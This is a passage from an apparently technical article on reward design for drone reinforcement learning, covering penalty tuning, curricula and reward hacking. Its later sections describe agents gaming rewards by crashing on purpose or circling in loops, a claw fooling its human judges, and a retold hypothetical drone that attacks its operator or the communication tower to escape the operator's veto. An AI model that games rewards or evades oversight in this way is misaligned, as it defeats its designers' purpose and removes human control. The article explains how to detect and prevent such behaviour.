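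The size of the penalty can't explain the difference, because both methods used the same rewards and penalties. Díez and Aznar attribute it to the training methods, but chance may have played a part. They compared only one controller from each method, and CEM's own results ranged from 14.55 to 20.38 sectors across the three settings they tried. The cautious controller was also not much safer around other robots, as its robots were in contact with one another 2.41 per cent of the time, against 2.69 per cent for CEM.

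For most drones, it is realistic to assume that a collision ends the flight. A test that lets a drone fly on after a collision can therefore rank a reckless policy above a careful one.

### Detours that use up the landing reserve

A drone can also respond to a large penalty by flying further than necessary. *Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors* (2026) varied the weights of reward terms for approaching the goal, facing it and staying away from obstacles. With a weight of 0.8 on obstacles, the drone stayed further from them but flew longer paths. With 0.8 on the goal, it collided more often. Equal weights gave the highest success rate.

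The trade-off also appears on real hardware. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017), a quadrotor learned to fly round an obstacle while a pilot stood by to prevent crashes. Giving more weight to uncertainty about collisions led to fewer crashes but worse task performance.

A longer path is not always a distortion, because some of the extra distance makes the flight safer. In *Time-optimal Flight in Cluttered Environments via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), removing the safety term raised the crash rate in a simulated forest from zero to 1.96 per cent. On a racing track with obstacles, the drone never crashed with or without the term.

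A detour is dangerous when it uses energy that the drone needs for landing. Suppose a delivery drone has enough charge for 300 seconds and the straight route takes 240. A detour round some trees takes 20 seconds longer and halves the risk of a collision, but it cuts the reserve from 60 seconds to 40. If wind uses up more than 60 seconds of reserve in 0.5 per cent of flights and more than 40 seconds in 2 per cent, the detour quadruples the risk of running out of charge before landing.

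| Risk per flight | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Empty battery | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Either | 0.7% | 2.1% |

If a collision and an empty battery have the same penalty, the straight route scores higher. The detour scores higher only if the collision penalty is more than 15 times the empty-battery penalty, ignoring the extra flight time. Raising the collision penalty from 10 to 500 while leaving the empty-battery penalty at 20 therefore makes the detour score higher, which halves collisions but triples the number of lost drones.

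Wang, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *UAV-assisted Joint Mobile Edge Computing and Data Collection*, deal with a similar conflict. Their simulated drones process or collect data for people on the ground, and radio interference gives them a reason to move away from one another. This uses energy, so the reward includes an energy penalty at each step:

energy penalty = weight × (energy used in the step − battery capacity / number of steps)

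Energy saved in one step offsets excess use in another, so without discounting, the penalty over a whole flight depends only on the total energy used. It discourages long detours, but it counts each joule the same whether the battery is full or nearly empty, so it does not specifically protect the energy reserved for landing.

### Landing too early

The same arithmetic that favours hovering can also favour landing early. With an empty-battery penalty of 200, the air-taxi rewards of Alvarez and colleagues favour continuing only if the chance of arrival is above 99.8 per cent. A healthy aircraft that arrives 99.5 per cent of the time would therefore score higher by diverting on every flight, provided it is certain to reach the other vertiport. An agent early in training that reaches its destination 70 per cent of the time would score higher by diverting even at the original penalty of 2.

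Direct evidence of this behaviour is scarce, partly because common measures don't show it. Alvarez and colleagues compared their controllers by the share of aircraft that reached any vertiport, so a needless diversion counted as a success.

### Unstable value estimates

Many learning methods train a second neural network, called the critic, to predict the return from each state, and the policy learns from its predictions. A large penalty for a rare event makes these predictions unreliable.

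Suppose a drone crashes in 1 per cent of its attempts at the passage. With a penalty of 500, flying is worth 4.9 points on average, so it is better than hovering. But if the critic learns from 100 attempts at a time, about 26 per cent of these batches contain two or more crashes, which pulls the batch average below zero and makes hovering look better. With a penalty of 100, this would take at least ten crashes in 100 attempts, which almost never happens. Such noise might be one reason a gate-collision penalty hindered learning for Verraest and colleagues, who dropped it.

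A faulty critic can also make a drone hover, even when no penalty is causing it to. Gao and colleagues describe a critic that assigns a higher value to the area just outside the goal than to arrival, so the drone may stall there. They prevent this by capping the critic's estimates during the simulated flights from which the policy learns. The cap is the arrival reward of 100, discounted for the fastest possible flight to the goal, plus the progress reward still to come. With a clear path and 1 metre to go, the cap is about 107 points. Almost no flight could earn more than the cap, so it corrects overestimates without changing the reward.

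### Counting time-outs separately

The last column of this table gives the share of attempts that ended with neither a collision nor a safe arrival. A success rate alone doesn't distinguish these flights from crashes.

| Test | Arrived without collision | Collided | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao's robot arm, crash penalty 0.2 | 92.5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hao's robot arm, crash penalty 10 | 90.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
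| ScanDreamer, simulated drone | 96.3% | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| AirDreamer, simulated drone | 59.6% | 28.8% | 11.6% |

As expected, a large penalty distorted the robot arm's behaviour. Multiplying the crash penalty by 50 removed most of the collisions, but the share of attempts that failed without a collision rose by more than the collision rate fell, so the success rate dropped slightly. This assumes that the success and collision figures come from the same attempts. Hao suggests, without testing the idea, that a very large penalty may outweigh the reward for approaching the target. The arm's clearance also varied widely between training runs, so a few bad runs may account for much of the rise in failures.

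A high share in the last column does not prove that a penalty is too large. Gao and colleagues trained AirDreamer, an earlier system, for the same number of steps as their own ScanDreamer, and both use the same crash and proximity penalties. But AirDreamer keeps no map, and its progress reward is based on the straight-line distance to the goal, which can lead a drone into dead ends.

*Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists rewards of 2 points for reaching the goal, 0.16 for leaving the permitted area, 0.08 for a crash and −1 for a time-out. Even if the two small values are missing minus signs, a time-out is by far the worst outcome. In simulation, the drone timed out in no more than 5 of 1,000 flights at any speed, while crashes rose from 8 at 1 metre per second to 110 at 6 metres per second. This fits a reward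 that discourages waiting much more than crashing, but the tests varied the speed, not the reward. Dutta and colleagues identify a different weakness, which is that the drone has too little memory to back out of a dead end.

Other studies don't establish how often large penalties stop drones from arriving. *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* lists success and collision rates among its measures, but no time-out rate. An experiment that varied only the crash penalty and recorded how each flight ended would show this.

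### Raising the penalty gradually

If a penalty of 100 is right for a skilled drone but too large for a beginner, the designer can start lower. In the passage example, a penalty of 20 lets a drone that crashes 20 per cent of the time gain 4 points per attempt. When the crash rate falls to 10 per cent, the penalty can rise to 80, and at 5 per cent it can reach 100. It is safer to base these increases on the measured crash rate than on the number of training steps, because a slow learner on a fixed schedule could face the full penalty too soon.

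*Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a general method for planning motion that starts with no collision penalty. The program first learns to stay close to a reference path that reaches the goal. The designers then introduce the penalty and raise it gradually.

Each increase in the penalty makes the critic's earlier predictions wrong. For a drone that crashes 10 per cent of the time, flying through the passage earns an average of 7 points at a penalty of 20 but only 1 point at a penalty of 80. The 2019 study reports that the changing penalty makes the critic's training targets noisy. To compensate, its method stores successful past actions and encourages the policy to repeat them in the same situations.

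A learned multiplier can make the penalty larger early in training than later, because that is when a drone usually exceeds the safety limit by the most. Tan and colleagues' multiplier started higher than it ended, and their drone still learned to reach the goal.

### Starting with easier flights

A curriculum, a sequence of training tasks that get harder, addresses the same problem by making crashes less likely early in training, and it can do so without changing the penalty.

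*Learning Minimum-Time Flight in Cluttered Environments* (2022) first trains a racing drone to fly slowly along paths known to be free of obstacles, then trains it to fly as fast as possible. Narrow passages are effectively even narrower at high speed, so an untrained drone would hit their sides more often.

Dutta and colleagues first train drones among widely spaced pillars and add a reward for staying near a route that a planning program worked out in advance. They then remove this reward and move on to denser pillars, panels and walls. In simulation, this combination gave the highest stable success rate and the shortest flights. Drones trained only with the planned routes learned quickly, but their success rate levelled off and then fell as the scenes became harder. Drones trained only on the sequence of scenes nearly matched the combined method's success rate, but learned more slowly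 and took longer to reach the goal.

Díez and Aznar lengthen the episodes during training instead, from 500 steps to 4,500. Suppose an early controller has a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision at each step. It would finish 61 per cent of the short episodes but about 1 per cent of the long ones. If training started with long episodes, nearly every candidate would fail, and it would be hard to select the better ones. Díez and Aznar expect that starting with long episodes would also favour controllers that stop and wait.

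### Scaling and capping

Some penalties become too large only because of their units. A reward may add metres, seconds and joules, and the term with the largest numbers then dominates. *UAV Trajectory Optimization via Improved Noisy Deep Q-Network* (2026) weights each penalty to balance these units. It gives safety terms higher weights and secondary goals lower ones, so that the secondary goals don't dominate learning.

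Wang and colleagues scale their penalty for leaving the permitted area in a similar way:

out-of-bounds penalty = distance outside / (ρ × longest possible move in one step)

Here ρ is a constant, so a larger ρ means a smaller penalty. Wang and colleagues chose this form to keep the accumulated penalty from becoming so large that it destabilises training. (As printed, the formula adds this amount to the reward, so ρ has to be negative for it to act as a penalty.)

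Dividing by the longest move reduces the penalty but does not cap it. If ρ has a size of 1, a drone that flies straight out at full speed loses 1 point after the first step outside, 2 after the second and 10 after the tenth, for a total of 55 over the ten steps. The division has the same effect as a smaller weight, but the designer can change the drone's top speed without retuning the penalty.

Capping the loss in any one step can change which behaviour scores highest. With a cap of 10 points, a crash penalty of 500 becomes 10, so a very close pass that loses 10 points would be as bad as a crash, apart from the rewards the drone loses when the crash ends the episode. Dividing the whole reward by 50 also shrinks the crash penalty from 500 to 10, but leaves the best policy unchanged.

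### Logging each reward term

Two different policies can have the same average return. A drone that always flies through the passage and crashes 10 per cent of the time, at a penalty of 100 per crash, averages −1. A drone that hovers outside and loses 1 point in step costs also averages −1. The designer can tell them apart by recording each term separately, since the first drone averages 9 points from passages and −10 from crashes, while the second has only the step cost.

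The log also shows when training reduces one risk but increases another. For Alvarez and colleagues' air taxis, separate totals for empty batteries and lost control would have shown this trade-off, which the average reward could not.

Logging each reward term shows how much it contributes to the return, but not how it changes behaviour. Dutta and colleagues tested this by removing their smoothness penalties one at a time and retraining the drone. Without the penalty on turning rate, the steering commands swung widely and rapidly. Without the penalty on acceleration, the swings were wide but slow. Without the penalty on jerk, meaning abrupt changes in the turning command, they were small and rapid. The same test on a crash or proximity penalty would show how much of a drone's hesitation comes from that term.

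## When penalties invite reward hacking

A drone that hovers outside a gap to avoid a crash penalty is useless, but the penalty has prevented a crash, as intended. A drone can also raise its score in a way that defeats the purpose of a reward or penalty, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a drone that loses points for time can crash on purpose to stop losing them.

### A formal definition

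Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions. The proxy is the one the program trains on, and the true reward measures what its designers want. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

proxy return of A > proxy return of B, but true return of A < true return of B

Their example is a household robot whose owner values cleaning each of three rooms equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic earns 1 point and cleaning just the other two rooms earns nothing, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one.

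Such harmless simplifications are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies can choose actions at random, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same score. Almost any reward function a drone designer writes is therefore hackable, though Skalse and colleagues add that training won't necessarily produce a policy that exploits this.

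*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition of an unhackable proxy too restrictive. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the 2024 paper's alternative definition, which requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Hacking occurs if the policy that scores highest on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For a delivery drone, the reference policy could be a conventional autopilot.

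Neither definition separates hacking from distortion, because a drone that hovers outside every gap can also have a high proxy return and a low true one. The difference is whether the behavior serves the purpose of the individual reward term. Hovering is distortion because it reduces crashes, as the crash penalty was meant to. Crashing to save time is hacking because it reduces the points lost to the step cost without making parcels arrive sooner, which was that term's purpose.

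### The deliberate crash

Suppose a drone loses 0.1 points per step, gains 10 for arriving and loses 5 for crashing, and either event ends the flight. At γ = 0.99, the step costs of an endless flight add up to 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 points. For a drone N steps from its goal,

value of flying on = −10 × (1 − 0.99ᴺ) + 10 × 0.99ᴺ = −10 + 20 × 0.99ᴺ

Crashing at once is worth −5. The two are equal when 0.99ᴺ = 0.25, at about 138 steps.

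| Steps to the goal | Flying on | Crashing at once, penalty 5 | Crashing at once, penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 | −5 | −10 |
| 100 | −2.7 | −5 | −10 |
| 138 | −5.0 | −5 | −10 |
| 200 | −7.3 | −5 | −10 |
| 500 | −9.9 | −5 | −10 |

With a penalty of 5, any drone more than 138 steps away scores higher by crashing than by flying on. Raising the penalty to 10 makes flying on better at every distance. The fault here was that the penalty was too small, so small penalties can be dangerous as well as large ones. A penalty slightly above 10 would be safer still, because at 500 steps a penalty of 10 puts flying on ahead by only 0.1 points, a difference that noise in the value estimate could easily hide.

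A drone in open air takes some time to reach an obstacle. By the same calculation, crashing scores higher than reaching the goal whenever the goal is more than 138 steps further away than the nearest obstacle.

Early in training, a drone may learn to crash even when it is close to the goal, because it has not yet reached the goal and received the arrival bonus. Without that bonus, its return comes only from crashing or wandering. Wandering scores below −5 after 69 steps, so crashing scores higher if the time limit is longer than that.

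Raising the arrival bonus from 10 to 100 is a poor remedy, because it only moves the limit from 138 to about 308 steps. Potential-based shaping can't remove the incentive either, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

*MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), a drone simulator, includes a hovering task with a much larger crash penalty of 100. At each step, the drone loses 1 point per metre of height error and smaller amounts for drift, speed and tilt, and it gains 0.5 points at the target. Episodes last up to 10 seconds. Suppose the drone acts 30 times a second and γ is 0.99. A drone early in training that is stuck 1 metre from the right height loses about 95 points over the episode, slightly less than it would by crashing. If it is stuck 1.5 metres too high, it loses about 143, more than it would by crashing. A drone that can reach the target has no such incentive to crash. The episode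 also ends if the drone climbs above 3 metres. If that doesn't count as a crash, a struggling drone can end the episode by climbing, without losing the 100 points.

Some designers add a survival reward, a small bonus for every step the drone stays in the air. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) uses one to discourage the drone from crashing or ending the episode. *cc-DRL* (2024) also uses one, for a quadrotor that changes shape in flight. Once that quadrotor can survive a whole episode, its survival rewards always add up to the same total and no longer influence what it learns.

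That works because those episodes have a fixed length. On a delivery, arrival ends the flight, so a survival reward can make the drone avoid arriving. In the example above, a survival reward of 0.1 points per step would cancel the step cost, and a reward above 0.2 would make endless hovering worth more than the arrival bonus.

Verraest and colleagues' racing drone cannot gain in this way because it normally earns points by continuing to fly. Nor can the fixed-wing aircraft, because its simulator puts it back after a violation.

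### The loop test

A drone may also collect the same reward repeatedly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand anecdotes, retells the best-known case, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. Without finishing the race, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. In the combat game StarCraft II, programs that earned points for damaging enemy shields let the shields regenerate so they could damage them again.

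In both cases the program is rewarded for a gain but loses nothing when the gain is undone. A designer can check for this with a loop test, which adds up the rewards, without discounting, along any path that returns the drone to its starting state. That state includes any information from earlier steps stored for the reward function. If the total is positive, the drone can gain more reward by repeating the path.

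Even a small profit matters. At γ = 0.99, a loop that takes ten steps and earns 1 point is worth about 10 points if the drone repeats it for ever, as much as the arrival bonus in the crash example. A battery limits the number of laps but doesn't remove the incentive, so the test should ignore the charge used. Potential-based shaping always passes. A payment for returning home can fail if a healthy drone can collect it after every short hop. (A patrol drone is an exception, since its designer wants it to fly in loops.)

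In *OVRL-v2*, Yadav, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) found such a loop in a simulated ground agent that had to navigate indoors to the place shown in a photograph. They used an earlier reward function that gave the agent a reward for turning towards the goal only when it was within a set radius of it. The agent entered the radius, turned to face the goal, left, turned back while outside, and repeated this without ever ending the episode.

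Yadav and colleagues fixed this by treating the agent as facing directly away from the goal whenever it is outside the radius. Leaving the radius then cancels all the reward the agent gained by turning, and the penalty for each step makes the loop a net loss. With one type of network, the score for finding the goal by a short path rose from 27.9 to 33.5 under the new reward, while the success rate stayed at about 60 per cent. They suspect that earlier researchers missed the fault because it appears only when training is on a large enough scale, which would mean that a reward that seems safe in a small experiment could fail in a larger one.

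In the second case, from *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023), Huck, Kaiser and colleagues trained a simulated factory worker to expose faults in a wheeled robot's collision avoidance. The worker earned 100 to 200 points for causing a collision and up to 1 point per step for being close to the moving robot. It often learned to walk in front of the robot, trigger an emergency stop, step away so that the robot restarted, and repeat this until time ran out.

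Ending the run when the worker stayed too long in the robot's safety zone reduced the reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. Huck and colleagues then rewarded the worker only once, at the end, for the riskiest moment. A second near miss no longer added to the reward, and they found no further hacking. Tan and colleagues' measure of close passes by drones works similarly.

### Hovering by the pad

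A hovering drone is in the same state one step later, so hovering is the shortest closed path. A reward for staying steady near a landing pad therefore fails the loop test.

*Curriculum-based Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Robust Stabilization of a Quadrotor* (2025) gives a drone 2 points for every step in which it is level and close to its target. This suits the paper's task, which is to stay at the target. If a designer reused the term for landing, hovering beside the pad would be worth up to 200 points at γ = 0.99. If touching down earned 100 points and nothing afterwards, the drone would score higher by staying in the air.

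*TornadoDrone* (2024) trains a drone to land in strong wind with a reward that rises as the drone gets closer to its target, in episodes of up to 20 seconds. If a drone collects such a reward at every step, touchdown has to earn more reward than hovering just above the pad until the episode ends.

*Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Multi-Rotor Landing on Moving Platforms* (2023) discourages the drone from delaying its landing in three ways. The drone earns points for reducing its distance from the platform, not for being close to it. Each step has a cost, and running out of time counts as a failure, as does flying out of the permitted area.

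### Tracing a published landing reward

Neves, Branco and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Learning-based Approach for Autonomous Landing of UAV*, published a landing reward in enough detail to apply the loop test. Their drone moves on a grid with 1-metre cells and can fly forwards, backwards, left, right or down. At each step it earns the change in a score that rises as it approaches the pad:

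score = −100 × √(Kₓ × x² + K_y × y² + K_z × z²)

Here x and y are the horizontal distances to the pad, z is the height, and the K values are weights. The reward uses this approach score outside a landing zone around the pad, and mainly the height inside it. A successful landing earns 400 points.

When a drone leaves the zone, the printed algorithm replaces the stored previous score with the approach score. It then calculates the current score with the same symbol and subtracts one from the other. If both scores refer to the drone's new position, the difference is zero.

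Suppose all the weights are 1, the drone is 4 metres up, and the edge of the zone lies between 1 and 2 metres horizontally from the pad. The drone's approach score is −447 when it is 2 metres from the pad horizontally and −412 when it is 1 metre away.

| Move | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Enters the zone | −412 − (−447) | 35 |
| Leaves the zone | −447 − (−447) | 0 |
| Re-enters the zone | −412 − (−447) | 35 |

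Read this way, the reward fails the loop test, because the drone gains 35 points by entering and loses nothing by leaving. Looping would also earn more reward than landing immediately. Entering, descending and landing is worth about 710 points at the paper's discount factor of 0.99. Each lap delays this by two steps, which lowers its value by about 14 points, so the drone's net gain per lap is about 21 points.

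The fault may be only in the published description, not in the program. If the program stores the approach score of the position the drone has just left, leaving the zone subtracts 35 points and the loop earns nothing. Deleting the special rule would also remove the fault. The previous score would then be the height score of −400, so leaving the zone would subtract 47 points and each lap would lose 12.

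Neves and colleagues' drone did land in three outdoor trials, in wind of up to 4 metres per second. It flew to the zone, descended almost vertically and touched down an average of 25 centimetres from the centre of the pad. Either their program differs from the printed version, or the drone never learned the loop during training.

### Avoiding the measurement

A program can also leave the hazard as it is and change what the reward function measures. Dharna and colleagues describe a robotic claw that learned from human judgements of video clips. The people saw the scene from only one angle, and the claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

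A drone could do something similar if its proximity penalty came from its own camera. Turning the camera away from a wall would remove the penalty as well as flying away from the wall would. The drone would still look away from walls after training, when the penalty no longer applies. Designers can prevent this by calculating the penalty from the simulator's exact geometry, which the drone cannot influence.

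Exact geometry doesn't help if the check is too infrequent, as with the once-a-second check of no-fly zones. It also doesn't help if the penalized category is too narrow. Cone and colleagues, for example, had to add a second penalty because the reversal penalty wasn't enough.

### How few drone cases there are

First-hand accounts of reward hacking by drones are rare, and the clearest come from simulation. *Learning to Recharge* describes one case, in which the drone crashed after the researchers raised the discount factor.

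*Self-Inspection Method of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Power Plants* (2023) reports a less certain case. Its simulated drone's score occasionally fell to a large negative value late in training. The paper suggests one possible explanation: some targets were so close to a building that the drone could reach them only by crashing, and the bonus offset the penalty. It proposes a larger crash penalty. But if the two balanced, they wouldn't produce a large negative score, and the paper also mentions strong wind as a possible cause. If some targets can't be reached safely, moving them would be better than increasing the penalty.

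The small number of reports doesn't show that the problem is rare. Dharna and colleagues note that such stories usually circulate informally among researchers. A team that finds a loop during development may correct the reward and publish only the final version.

### Colonel Hamilton's story

A famous example of reward hacking by a drone appears to have been hypothetical. At a London conference in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone attacking its own operator in a simulation. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, he later said that he "mis-spoke" and that it was a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Full Fact could not check every simulation the Air Force or its partners may have run, but found no evidence for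 the original story (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

In the story, a drone earns points for destroying missile sites, and a human operator decides whether it may strike. When the operator refuses permission, the drone loses possible points, so it kills the operator. Its trainers then subtract points for killing the operator, and the drone instead destroys the communication tower that carries the operator's orders.

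The story depends on several premises:

1. The drone earns points for destroying a site but none for obeying an order not to.
2. It can aim at anything, including its operator and the tower.
3. Destroying the tower has no penalty, or only a small one.
4. If no order arrives, the drone may fire.

The fourth premise conflicts with the story, in which a human gives final permission. Suppose there are ten sites worth 10 points each, the operator would forbid striking four of them, and killing the operator subtracts 100 points.

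| Behaviour | Silence means yes | Silence means no |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the operator | 60 | 60 |
| Kill the operator | 0 | −100 |
| Destroy the tower | 100 | 0 |

Destroying the tower scores highest only if the drone is allowed to fire without permission. If it needs an explicit order for each strike, cutting the link leaves it with no points. The War Zone asked whether a system that needed human approval could have rewritten its own limits.

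Even if all four premises hold, the drone would have to learn that destroying the tower helps. A program that learns by trial and error first has to destroy it by chance, in a simulator that models the tower, allows the attack and then stops the orders. It also has to connect the attack with rewards that come much later. If the four forbidden strikes take place about 100 steps after the attack, their 40 points are discounted to about 15 at γ = 0.99, and after 300 steps to about 2. The drone would also have to repeat the sequence often enough for training to reinforce it.

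A program that plans ahead with a model of the world could find this behaviour without the accident, but its model would have to show that orders travel through the tower. In both cases, the drone could behave this way without any hostility towards its operator, as long as flights score higher when the orders stop.

Hamilton called the outcome plausible even without an experiment. The reward calculation holds if all the premises do, but a simulator that met them would be unusual. The story is more useful for showing why separate penalties are a weak defence. The penalty for killing the operator blocks one way of stopping the orders but leaves the other open. The War Zone asked why the designers would subtract points for attacking friendly forces instead of making such attacks impossible.

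Designers could also give the drone 10 points for each forbidden strike it doesn't carry out. Obeying would then earn 100 points, the same as destroying the tower, so any points lost by attacking the tower would make obeying the better choice. But if the reward for holding back were larger than the reward for a strike, the drone could gain by choosing targets the operator was certain to forbid.

### Checks before flight

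Skalse and colleagues' definition suggests looking for two flights that the reward function and a human judge rank in opposite orders. The designer collects sample flights, including bad ones, and asks people to rank them without seeing the scores. The designer then calculates each flight's return with the same code, discount factor and time limit as in training.

Here are four flights by a drone with a healthy battery, scored with the reward from the deliberate-crash example. Landing away from the goal ends the flight but has no reward or penalty.

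| Flight | Human ranking | Return, crash penalty 5 | Return, crash penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers after 150 steps | 1 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Lands in a field after 20 steps | 2 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Hovers until the 300-step limit | 3 | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| Crashes after 5 steps | 4 | −5.2 | −10.0 |

With the smaller penalty, crashing scores higher than delivering. The larger penalty gives crashing the lowest score, but landing in a field still scores highest, a fault that calculating only the crash score would not have revealed. Subtracting 10 points for abandoning a delivery would correct this, as long as the deduction didn't apply in an emergency. The crash penalty would then have to rise too, so that crashing still scored lower than landing.

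The judges should see several views of each flight and the recorded distances to obstacles. Otherwise, like the people who watched the claw, they may approve of a flight because the camera angle hides a close pass.

People can rank only the flights they are shown, and few designers would think to include a lagoon full of reappearing targets. The second check is therefore to search for high-scoring failures. A designer can train several policies for longer than usual, with larger networks, and inspect the highest-scoring flights for crashes, loops, time-outs and entries into closed zones. The designer needs to log these events separately from the reward.

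Reinforcement learning can also search for failures, and *Automated System-level Testing of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2024) uses it to test drone software. In Huck and colleagues' tests of the wheeled robot, the version that based its reward on the single riskiest moment found more collisions than random testing in 24 of 27 configurations. But it tended to find the same kinds of collision repeatedly, and the collisions were only slightly more varied than with random testing. Designers should therefore use both reinforcement learning and random testing.

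Developers have to repeat both checks after every change to the reward or the simulator. When the StarCraft researchers stopped their programs from exploiting the regenerating shields, the programs found a way to break the simulator instead.
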